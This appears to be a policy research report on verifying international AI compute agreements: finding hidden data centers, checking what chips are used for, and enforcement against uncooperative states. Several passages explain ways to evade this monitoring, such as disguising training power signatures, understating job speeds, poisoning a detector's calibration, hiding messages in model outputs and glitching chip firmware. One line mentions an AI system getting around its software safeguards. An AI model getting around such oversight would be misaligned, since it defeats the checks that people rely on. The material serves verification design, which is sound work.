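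Thermal images can also show whether a building is in use. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises them to investors as a way to learn when a data center starts operating. SatVu sells the images, so its claim is not independent evidence that they work, but the physics is sound. Wasil and colleagues considered infrared imaging particularly promising for concealed sites because heat is hard to mask.

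Heat is harder to detect when it goes into a large body of water. Teague and colleagues found that thermal satellites probably wouldn't detect an underwater cluster of 150 to 200 megawatts except in shallow, calm water. But they think a state would be more likely to hide a site underground or disguise it as industry on land. Building at sea requires shipyards and cable-laying ships that are visible to satellites, and large training runs need frequent repairs, which are harder to make underwater. Meta's Llama 3.1 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

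A site above about 10 megawatts usually needs its own substation with large transformers, which manufacturers build to order. Utilities have records of the connection and the site's power use. Data centers tend to draw a high, steady load day and night, unlike offices and shops. An outside government could obtain these records from a cooperative host state or by spying.

An operator can avoid the grid by generating its own power, but gas turbines need fuel deliveries or a pipeline and have visible exhaust stacks. In the United States, both turbines and backup diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, and the application often gives the site's address and owner and each generator's capacity. A military site may have no public permits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that some aircraft carriers have reactors that can produce up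 to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A determined state might therefore be able to power a large cluster without using the public grid.

Water use is another possible sign. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a 140-megawatt site cooled entirely by evaporation would use

140 million watts / 2.4 million joules per kg ≈ 58 kg per second

or about 5,000 cubic meters a day, enough to fill two Olympic swimming pools. A 10-megawatt site would use about 360 cubic meters, which is easy to overlook in a town's water supply. Many data centers recirculate their water or cool with air, so low water use doesn't rule anything out. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a rough proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests combining water data with electricity records, satellite images and job advertisements.

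Purchase records can show who is buying AI chips before anyone finds the data center. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* finds that the Chinese military is acquiring advanced US chips, based on thousands of AI-related documents that the military published over three years. The weakness of this method is that a military can stop publishing its purchases.

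Informants may be the best source of information about a small or well-hidden site. They could include engineers, electricians, delivery drivers and neighbors. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying for verified information and cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. In one case the SEC paid three people $83 million. A government looking for a foreign military's data center would have to fund the reward itself, since it is unlikely to collect a fine.

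### What Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI runs the best-documented public search for data centers. It starts with news, company announcements, social media and its own earlier research, then examines satellite images and permits. When it knows only which county a data center is in, it sometimes searches the area by eye. It found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, by looking for freshly cleared land and comparing the buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana.

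To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling equipment and counts the units and fans:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

"IT power" is the power for the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies. If the analyst knows which chips are inside, dividing IT power by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips. The answer depends heavily on the type of chip. At the ratios above, 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 120,000 H100-equivalents with the chips in today's largest sites, or about 500,000 with those projected for 2028.

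The power estimates are fairly good. Epoch AI expects 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Google site in Omaha, its model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity from seven cooling towers, almost exactly what a permit implied. The model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the other reference values. But Epoch AI had tuned the model using the same reference data, so this is not an independent test. The analyst also has to identify the equipment correctly. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building's size.

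Satellite images can also be used to correct what companies say about their data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that images of sites in Memphis and Ajman, United Arab Emirates, contradicted company announcements.

By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. A year earlier the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

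The 46% figure is not the chance of finding a hidden site. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so a well-funded agency could find many more openly built data centers. But most of the sites Epoch AI has found belong to companies that announced them or applied for permits, which a state hiding a cluster would not do.

The gaps also matter more for enforcement than the total suggests. Epoch AI says that sites under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. A standard Amazon data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, yet it has no obvious cooling fans outside. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, only three of the 86 sites in one version of the data are Chinese. Strider's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), however, reports that China is building a network of more than 250 AI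 data centers. Many of those may be too small for Epoch AI's list, but the difference is still large enough to matter.

### The size at which power stops being useful

Power use helps find undeclared data centers as long as investigators can check every facility that looks similar. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the lower limit for satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, mainly because of cooling. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and a 10-megawatt cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to about 18,000 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A 1-megawatt site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-meter container.

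An automated classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer showed the same pattern. It identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit, and *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its 10-megawatt figure is based on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

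Electricity records have a similar limit. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At the 70 inspections a month considered earlier for export audits, visiting 1,325 sites would take about a year and a half, and 30,000 about 36 years. Cryptocurrency mines can also draw more than 10 megawatts, and their demand can be as steady as a data center's. The US government has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, some using up to 500 megawatts.

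The table shows how much compute an operator could run on 10 megawatts, and how long it would take to reach the EU's and California's thresholds for a training run. The figures are based on an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each H100-equivalent, as in the earlier examples.

| Chips | Power per H100-equivalent, with cooling | H100-equivalents on 10 MW | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
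|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 kW | 7,000 | 40 days | 13 months |
| Largest sites, April 2026 | 1.1 kW | 9,000 | 32 days | 10 months |
| Projected for July 2028 | 0.26 kW | 39,000 | 7 days | 2.5 months |

The last row may be too optimistic about chip efficiency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, 10 megawatts would power about 26,000 H100-equivalents by mid-2028. Under either estimate, a site near the limit of satellite detection could train a model above California's threshold within a few months.

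Enforcing some proposed treaties would require finding far smaller clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* examines one such treaty, which would require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, and satellites and electricity records are nearly useless for finding a cluster that small.

### The chances of finding a hidden project

Published estimates range from cautious to quite optimistic. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that agencies could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them. If someone did, it concludes that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 might go undetected, though the largest would be difficult to hide. It also uses sales data to estimate that about a million chips have no known owner, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

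In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a more specific estimate for "Plan A", its proposed deal between the United States and China. As quoted by a reader in the discussion under *Plan A*, the estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both sides are competent. The group is 80% confident that China would then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute before the United States had unambiguous evidence. Its median estimate of the secret project's size is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection.

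The project's 1.5 million H100-equivalents would have been more than 7% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its share is under 1.4% only because the group expects the world to have at least five times as much compute by the time of the deal. With the chips projected for 2028, the project would need about 390 megawatts, or roughly 40 sites of 10 megawatts each. The post says members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

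*Introducing Plan A*, by the same group, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that states could declare. The 98.5% figure is plausible for a deal in which both governments open the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and others, but it shouldn't be read as a detection rate for satellites, since Epoch AI has located only about half of the world's compute from public sources.

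The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to advanced AI development, has studied a harder case, a secret training run spread over many small sites. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that several detection methods together would make such a run highly unlikely to stay secret. Since each site could be too small for satellites to recognize, that conclusion has to rest largely on other evidence, such as purchase records and informants.

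Detection also has to happen in time. Epoch AI found that large US sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, which gives analysts many chances to notice them. Converting a warehouse into a 10-megawatt site would give them far fewer. If a yearly search had a 30% chance of finding the site, the chance of finding it within three years would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. By then the operator could have finished many training runs.

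Baker and colleagues are therefore probably right to treat satellite images and public information as supplements to their six main layers of verification. Those layers are security features in chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors that measure power, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. The power sensors go inside known data centers and are not meant to find hidden ones.

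### What power use shows about the work

The regular rhythm of a training run shows up in power use as well as in network traffic, because the chips work in step. If 10,000 chips each vary by 300 watts in unison, the site's demand swings by

10,000 × 300 W = 3 MW

When 10,000 chips serve unrelated users, their power draws vary roughly independently, so most of the ups and downs cancel out. If each chip's draw varies by 300 watts, the total typically swings by only √10,000 × 300 W, or 30 kilowatts. In a training run, the chips' draws rise and fall together, so 100,000 chips could produce swings of tens of megawatts, which a meter outside the building can easily register.

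Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested how much a single chip's power use reveals about its workload. He used a current probe to make 930 five-second recordings of an H200, sampling ten million times a second. The chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. A classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model to answer users) and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 0.955 over the three classes. The clearest sign of training was the moment when the chip updates the model's parameters.

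An error rate of 3% could still produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 monitored chips are doing forbidden training, and the classifier is right about 97% of each group. It would flag about 10 chips that are doing forbidden training and 30 that aren't. Training runs last for weeks, so more recordings would help average out random errors, but the classifier would keep flagging any program it consistently mistakes for training.

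The experiment also required a probe next to the chip, so an enforcer would need access to the building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies the more useful case of a meter that measures a whole data center. The meter records the combined power use of one large workload, either training or inference, and smaller training jobs. The detector searches for a repeating rhythm whose frequency drifts slowly, using a standard method for finding the most likely path through noisy measurements. The paper had no real data-center measurements and used data from a model originally developed to study power-grid stability, so the results depend on how closely real sites resemble that model.

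Operators can blur the signal by smoothing the swings or filling in the dips, though this takes extra equipment, uses more energy or slows the work. Gargiulo recorded another 680 traces of training disguised as inference in four ways, but says this was not a comprehensive test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says such signals can probably be spoofed. Large swings in demand can also damage equipment and destabilize the grid, so operators have a legitimate reason to smooth them, and a smooth signal isn't evidence of cheating.

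Training by reinforcement learning can be hard to detect even when no one disguises it. In the Prime Intellect run, about four-fifths of the compute went into generating attempts at problems, which is inference. A meter could correctly classify most of that work as inference without showing that its purpose was training.

### What reports from chips add

Power readings become more useful when an enforcer knows how many chips a site should have. Suppose an operator declares 20,000 H100s, which should draw about 28 megawatts, but the utility's meter shows 45. The extra 17 megawatts could run about 12,000 more H100s. Signed replies from the chips can confirm that the declared 20,000 are present. If the chips also kept reliable activity records that showed they were idle half the time, the unexplained demand would be larger.

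The comparison is much cruder with only a satellite image. An estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.4 could put a 28-megawatt site anywhere between 20 and 39 megawatts, so about 8,000 extra H100s could go unnoticed. To catch a smaller discrepancy, the enforcer needs the electricity records or a meter at the site.

Analysts can also use chip reports to estimate what size of site to look for. If 50,000 registered H100s stopped replying at about the same time, running them together somewhere else would take about 70 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that if a treaty kept every new chip in a monitored facility, inspectors would have to search for hidden sites only when the treaty began, because no new chips could reach those sites later.

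None of this helps with a site full of Huawei chips, or of older chips that no registry lists. There is no declared total to compare with the power reading, and no chip stops reporting when the site opens. The enforcer has only evidence gathered from outside the site and whatever informants can provide, and would need to get inspectors into the building to learn more.

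## Verifying what the chips are used for

Inspectors inside a data center can count the chips, but a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace in them. Use verification means checking what work the chips have done. A regulator may want to check three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- **How much compute a job used.** The EU's and California's thresholds depend on this number.
- **Whether the job was training or serving users.** A treaty that capped training runs would need this, because a busy site can perform 10²⁶ operations just by answering questions.
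- **Whether a particular model or dataset was involved.** If a rule allowed companies to serve only models that had passed a safety test, the regulator would have to know that the model answering users was the one that passed.

### Four ways to check a job

| Method | Whom the regulator must trust | Secrets exposed | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs from the provider or developer | The company that keeps them | Few, if they contain only totals | False or missing entries |
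| Re-running a sample of the work | Whoever controls the machines that repeat it | The model, code and data, unless those machines keep them sealed | Work missing from the records, or records designed to pass |
| Devices on the network | The makers of the devices, and the guards who look for other links | Fingerprints of the traffic, then samples of the traffic itself | A hidden link, or a message disguised as ordinary traffic |
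| The chip's own meter and signed reports | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Only what the report contains, if the design works | A stolen key, altered firmware, or chips without the meter |

Logs are the cheapest evidence to collect and the easiest to falsify, but regulators still rely on them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all depend on compute figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to check them.

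One way to test the logs is "compute accounting", which checks whether the reported jobs add up to everything the chips could have done. Suppose a site runs 20,000 H100s for 100 days, which gives 48 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. If the operator can account for more than about 86% of the site's chip-hours with verified jobs, too little remains for a secret run of that size. A site with 200,000 chips would have to account for about 98.6% over the same period.

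An operator can free up chip time for secret work by understating how fast its declared jobs run. If a job runs at 40% of peak speed and the operator reports 30%, a quarter of the reported time is free for something else. At the smaller site, that could be 12 million chip-hours, more than enough for the secret run. The verifier therefore needs an independent estimate of how fast each job should run, as well as a list of jobs.

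### Re-running a sample of the work

To make a training run checkable, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. The developer computes a hash of each checkpoint and of the data used since the last one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The verifier receives the hashes immediately, so the developer can't rewrite the records later.
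3. The verifier picks some intervals at random.
4. A machine that both sides trust loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The same formula gives the number of intervals to repeat and the number of servers to test in an inspection. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record.

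Re-running a computation to check it can give slightly different numbers even if no one cheated. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A verifier who tolerates small differences leaves some room for cheating, for example by hiding messages in a model's answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that the differences are mostly avoidable. Repeated runs matched in every bit when the chip model, software and number format were the same and the verifier knew how many requests the chip had processed together. Recording that count adds one number per pass through the model and doesn't slow the work. Some compressed models were an exception because their software adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

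Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact results of four Nvidia chips, including the H100. A verifier could therefore check results without trusting, or even owning, the chip that produced them. However, an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues put the overhead of emulating AI chips at around 10,000-fold, so this method would suit only small samples. The experiments covered models answering prompts, not training, which is harder to repeat because it involves many more chips and steps.

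Spot checks of served answers are closer to practical use. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that people can already apply when a model always picks its most likely next word. The checker needs the model's parameters, so a customer can check a provider of open models but not a company that keeps its model secret. *ReplayAudit* (2026) covers fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and has the same limitation because its auditor sees the model's state. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes repeating sampled blocks of training or serving inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor. This protects proprietary models but makes the result depend on the enclave's security.

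Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need for a trusted machine. They show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it, but they are still too inefficient for large training runs.

Re-running the work also can't detect every false record. A developer could join the records of two different training runs, leaving one faulty interval among perhaps 10,000. A random sample of 100 would have a 1% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues recommend tests that need little compute on every interval, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's parameters. A developer could also write "training" code that copies finished parameters out of the data. Re-running this code would reproduce the recorded result exactly, so someone has to examine the code as well, but reliable tests for disguised code don't exist yet.

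### Devices outside the chip

A network tap copies data as it passes through a cable. Taps between chips could show whether the data matches the declared job, but the fastest links carry around a terabyte per second and are often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip. Baker and colleagues expect tapping these links to require new hardware around the chip. Links between servers are easier to reach and carry around 100 gigabytes per second. One tap would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it would have to record only samples. Nobody has yet found a way to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

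In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting the tap in a simpler place, the connection between the data center and the outside world. Their device rewrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, evens out the timing, and hashes the contents. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator can check this with a passive splitter, which divides a beam of light without electronics. Later, the verifier can choose some hashes and require the operator to send the traffic behind them to a sealed facility, which checks whether the answers came from the declared model.

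This design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, which is an advantage when the sides are rivals. It would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the network, but it wouldn't prevent the training itself. Guards would still have to stop someone from carrying the model out on a drive, and the operator would have to store all the traffic until the verifier no longer needed it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. So far they have published a specification but no results from a working device.

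Sensors are further along in testing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a probe clamped to the power supply of one H200 to record 23.4 hours of current. Earlier classifiers learned to recognize training from labeled power traces, but this detector learned only the patterns of the declared work and flagged anything that didn't match. It caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among periods of serving, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a real system would need to combine readings or wait for repeated alarms.

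The detector also depends on clean recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed every sample from a run that mixed training and serving about equally. It raised no extra false alarms, so the verifier would have had no warning. An operator who knew when the verifier was making the recordings could therefore do some training during them to keep the detector from catching a similar run later. Kimpson's experiment used a very small model on one chip. The current also doesn't reveal which model or dataset the chip is using.

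### The chip's own meter

A signed report from the chip could in principle support all three claims. Baker and colleagues outline how it might work:

1. When the chip starts up, it accepts only approved firmware. This feature is called secure boot.
2. The operator declares whether the job is training or serving, and where in memory the model and data are.
3. The firmware checks the declaration against what the program does, counts the operations, and hashes the model and data.
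4. The chip signs the report with its device key and adds one to a counter that can't go backward, so a missing report leaves a gap.

Counting operations is the easiest part of verification. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. Checking the operator's declaration is much harder, because the operator could disguise one model as another or scatter the model through memory.

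Some of the tools needed to verify what chips are used for already exist. Baker and colleagues describe an open-source program that certifies, in a limited way, how a model was produced, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. These projects show that a protected computer can run a secret test on a model. However, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, confidential computing was not ready to cover a whole training cluster as of April 2026.

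### How ready the hardware designs are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by the engineer Samar Ansari, rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to deployment. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes, and engineers could build "near-term" ones without fundamental research. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without working prototypes, and "speculative" covers ideas with no clear way to build them. Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work and ran no new tests.

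Physical inspection, cloud providers' usage records and coarse power monitoring are all in the first group. The designs that would put use verification or limits into hardware are further off:

| Design | What it would do | Rating, April 2026 | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | Count operations and report a total | Requires R&D | Debugging counters in the H100 |
| Expiring licenses | Slow or stop a chip unless someone renews its license | Requires R&D | Signed firmware in AI chips, and an Intel product that unlocks processor features by license |
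| Link limits | Stop small groups of chips from joining a large training run | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it | Fast links within groups, but no enforced limit between them |
| Flexible guarantee processors | Check rules next to the chip and control its connections | Requires R&D | Detailed designs and a prototype that measures power |
| Throttling | Reduce a chip's AI performance by degrees | Not rated, because it came later | A simulation |

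**Metering** could use many small circuits instead of the existing counters. One design spreads 10,000 security blocks over the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Each block would have an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and an attacker would have to defeat many of them. But Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for good defenses against an attacker who measures their power use or disturbs their voltage.

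An expiring license gives a chip's owner a reason to send reports, because the regulator can wait for them before renewing, but the license itself doesn't show what the chip is used for. Under one proposal, a chip without a current license would run at 1% of its normal speed, so a 100-day training run would take about 27 years. The power to withhold licenses would also give one government leverage over every country that bought the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the owner issue its own licenses from a few designated chips while the verifier watches. The verifier would then learn how many chips were active but couldn't turn them off.

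**Link limits** make one kind of use, such as large-scale training, impractical, so the verifier needs to know less about each job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The group could still serve users, because sending text takes little bandwidth. If the chips were H100s, one group working alone for a year would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the EU's threshold.

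A limit that separates the two uses is hard to set. Suppose the group serves 100,000 words or word parts per second, each wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting, so it needs about 20 megabytes per second. At that speed, sending a full copy of a 405-billion-parameter model would take over 11 hours, far too long for ordinary training. But compression like that used in the Covenant training run would cut the time to less than five minutes, and participants in that run didn't need to exchange updates at every step. A link limit would still waste a violator's time and chips, but it can no longer rule out a large run by itself.

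**Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG)** would add a "guarantee processor" to an AI chip and put both in a secure enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) favors placing this processor between the chip and the network, for example by replacing the network card. The processor could read the data going in and out, without relying on the chip's own reports, and block the connection if the chip broke a rule. Its code would be open to inspection, and governments could agree on who must approve changes to the rules.

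*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how such processors could sign a receipt for each piece of work and combine the receipts into one statement about the whole job. An enclosure that reveals tampering would be enough for statements about past work, but guaranteeing future behavior would require one that disables the chip when someone breaks in. Petrie and Aarne wanted systems ready for large-scale use by 2027, but the full design looks unlikely to meet that date, given its rating in April 2026.

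**Throttling** is the newest of these ideas. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, July 2026) proposed four controls on a chip's memory system. One adds a delay whenever the chip fetches data from the L2 cache, a shared store. At the highest setting, this reduced the speed of generating text by 80% but the speed of reading a prompt by only 3%. Shrinking the usable cache had almost the opposite effect. Each control would need at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits, and the slowest took about 80,000 clock cycles to take full effect, which is less than a tenth of a millisecond.

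These results come from a simulation of an A100 serving models, so they don't show how well the controls would slow training or what they would do in a real chip. Ma and colleagues also assume that nobody can alter the hardware, because they were mainly concerned with an AI system getting around its software safeguards. A throttle limits what a chip can do after someone decides to intervene, but it provides no evidence about what the chip was doing before.

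### Proving facts about a job to a rival

The case for on-chip mechanisms is strongest when verifying how chips are used. People can count chips and check where they are, but only the chip is involved in every operation. It could sign a statement that a run used 8 × 10²⁴ operations and a certain dataset, and a distrustful rival could check the signature without seeing the model. Logs and ordinary inspections cannot provide that much detail while keeping the model secret.

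The chip has better access to the facts than an outside device, which has to infer them from traffic or power use, but access isn't enough if the firmware can't identify which numbers are the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also points out that compute can enter a job through its inputs. A developer could use 10²⁶ operations elsewhere to produce excellent training data, and the chip could then accurately report a run of 10²⁴. The rule would have failed unless the verifier could trace the data's origin.

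Secrecy seems easier to achieve. If the verifier receives only a total and a pass-or-fail result, little information about the model can leak. Both sides can read the code that produces these outputs, but they still have to be sure that the chip runs only this code and, as *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out, that the keys it signs with haven't leaked.

Both are in doubt when the chip's owner is a state. Petrie and Aarne describe how attackers can make a chip accept unauthorized firmware by disturbing its voltage while it checks the firmware's signature. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the current US standard for tamper resistance, FIPS 140-3, wasn't designed specifically for attacks by states, and leading firms estimate that better protection would take 18 months to 4 years to develop. Ansari argues that even a state couldn't afford to alter thousands of chips one at a time,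 but a flaw inserted at the factory could affect every chip.

A verifier also has to trust how the chip was designed and made. American officials would have to believe reports from Huawei's chips, and Chinese officials reports from Nvidia's. Even if owners couldn't tamper with the chips, a rival government might still suspect the designer. Officials could take apart a random sample, but that destroys the chips and checks only the sample.

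Even a trustworthy feature would take years to reach most frontier chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years in total, with 1 to 4 years to add the feature to all leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones at the frontier. An agreement reached sooner would need another way to verify what most chips are used for.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) used software in a secure enclave on an ordinary processor to check training on older, untrusted AI chips with modest overhead. It covered only training designed to protect the privacy of people in the data. The method checks a declared job but doesn't show whether the chips also did other work. The result supports only part of Heim's argument that software can often replace special hardware, because the enclave is itself a hardware feature.

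Devices added to the data center are a more general alternative. In 2025, the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance* judged that states couldn't yet verify rules on data-center computing but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few years. It estimated that devices outside the chip might take as little as several months to design, build and install, compared with several years for new features inside it. Such devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rivals could make them together or inspect them more easily. One of the report's two schemes would use networking devices to hash all traffic, and the other would use the confidential computing already in some chips. Both would send the underlying data to a neutral data center for checking.

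This estimate is encouraging but depends on a lot of work that no one has done at scale. The report doesn't settle how much the networking scheme would cost or how hard it would be to build, and the devices would need guards, storage and a neutral site as well as engineers. Still, the estimate undermines the claim that only the chip can prove facts about a secret job. For an agreement in the next few years, added devices look more promising than new on-chip circuits, because they could cover old chips and wouldn't require rivals to trust each other's chip designers.

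On-chip reports could become more useful as verification has to be more precise. An outside sensor that leaves 10% of chip-hours unexplained may be enough to rule out a run of 10²⁵ operations at the 20,000-chip site, but at the 200,000-chip site the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for almost seven such runs.

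## Enforcement in states that refuse cooperation

Foreign inspectors need the host state's permission to visit, and sensors and network devices are useful only if it lets someone install them. A government might delay visits for months, bar inspectors altogether, or forbid its companies to answer foreign regulators. China's Data Security Law of 2021 already prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval. At the extreme, a state could openly shelter diverted chips and protect the people who use them.

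The table shows which of the five mechanisms would still work.

| Host state's conduct | Hardware mechanisms | Data-center inspection | Cloud KYC duties | Power and site monitoring | Supply-chain due diligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delays visits | Work | Weaker: the owner has time to borrow chips or build dummies | Work | Works, though electricity records may come late | Works |
| Bars inspectors | Work if owners keep the chips online | Fails | Work if providers may still report | Satellite images only | Works, and a blocked visit is a reason to stop selling |
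| Forbids firms to answer foreign regulators | Reports stop, and only the silence is informative | Fails | Fail for local providers | Satellite images only | Sellers can refuse buyers who may not answer questions |
| Openly shelters diverted chips | Reports stop, but a chip that needs a license could still shut down | Fails | Fail | Satellite images only | Limits new supply but not chips already there |

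Satellite images remain available throughout, and supply-chain checks hold up fairly well because many of the sellers are outside the host state.

### The record of US end-use checks

Inspection is the easiest method for a host state to block, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on it heavily. Its *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, covering goods of all kinds. Only 54 took place before the goods shipped. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the checks, an average of roughly 150 for each of the eleven posts listed in BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*. Two of those posts are in Beijing, and Hong Kong, Taipei and Singapore have one each.

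A U.S. export control officer in Beijing can't inspect a data center at will. The United States and China agreed on procedures for visits in 2004, and the Commerce Department hoped this would lead to more high-technology exports, according to FreightWaves' *China to ease stance on U.S. export end-use checks*. But Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach*, a summary of a 2023 congressional report, explains that checks in China needed Beijing's approval and had to happen within 180 days of shipment, while officers elsewhere had up to five years. If an AI chip works for five years, a 180-day limit rules out checks for about 90% of that time.

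In October 2022, after China had allowed no checks for more than two years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a policy that penalized Chinese companies for their government's refusal. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, if a check has not happened within 60 days of a request, BIS starts putting the company on its Unverified List, which adds paperwork and removes license exceptions. If the host government blocks the check for another 60 days, BIS starts moving the company to the Entity List. BIS acknowledges in *License requirements that apply to entities* that the reason for a listing may be outside the company's control.

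The policy seems to have worked in China. By December 2022, a senior BIS official saw a "change in attitude" at China's Ministry of Commerce (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China*, 2022). BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the policy's first year (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change*, 2024). In the same period, BIS moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. Russia had already lost access to most advanced US goods after invading Ukraine, so the threat gave Moscow little reason to cooperate.

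The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives figures that fit this account. BIS selected 84 exports to mainland China and Hong Kong for checks after shipment in fiscal 2021, when Beijing was blocking visits, then 62 in 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. The 2021 checks were presumably mostly in Hong Kong, or ended with the "unverified" rating that BIS gives when an officer can't complete a check. The 2024 figure is about one in every 10,000 exports, most of which were presumably ordinary goods.

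The audit also found that BIS had wasted some of the access it had. Of the 642 checks selected from 2020 to 2024, 99 were still open in the agency's system, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. In 13 cases, staff had failed to put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on a watch list. Managers learned about the backlog from the auditors. BIS has accepted the audit's recommendations, and the administration has asked for money to send more officers abroad, according to Axios (2025).

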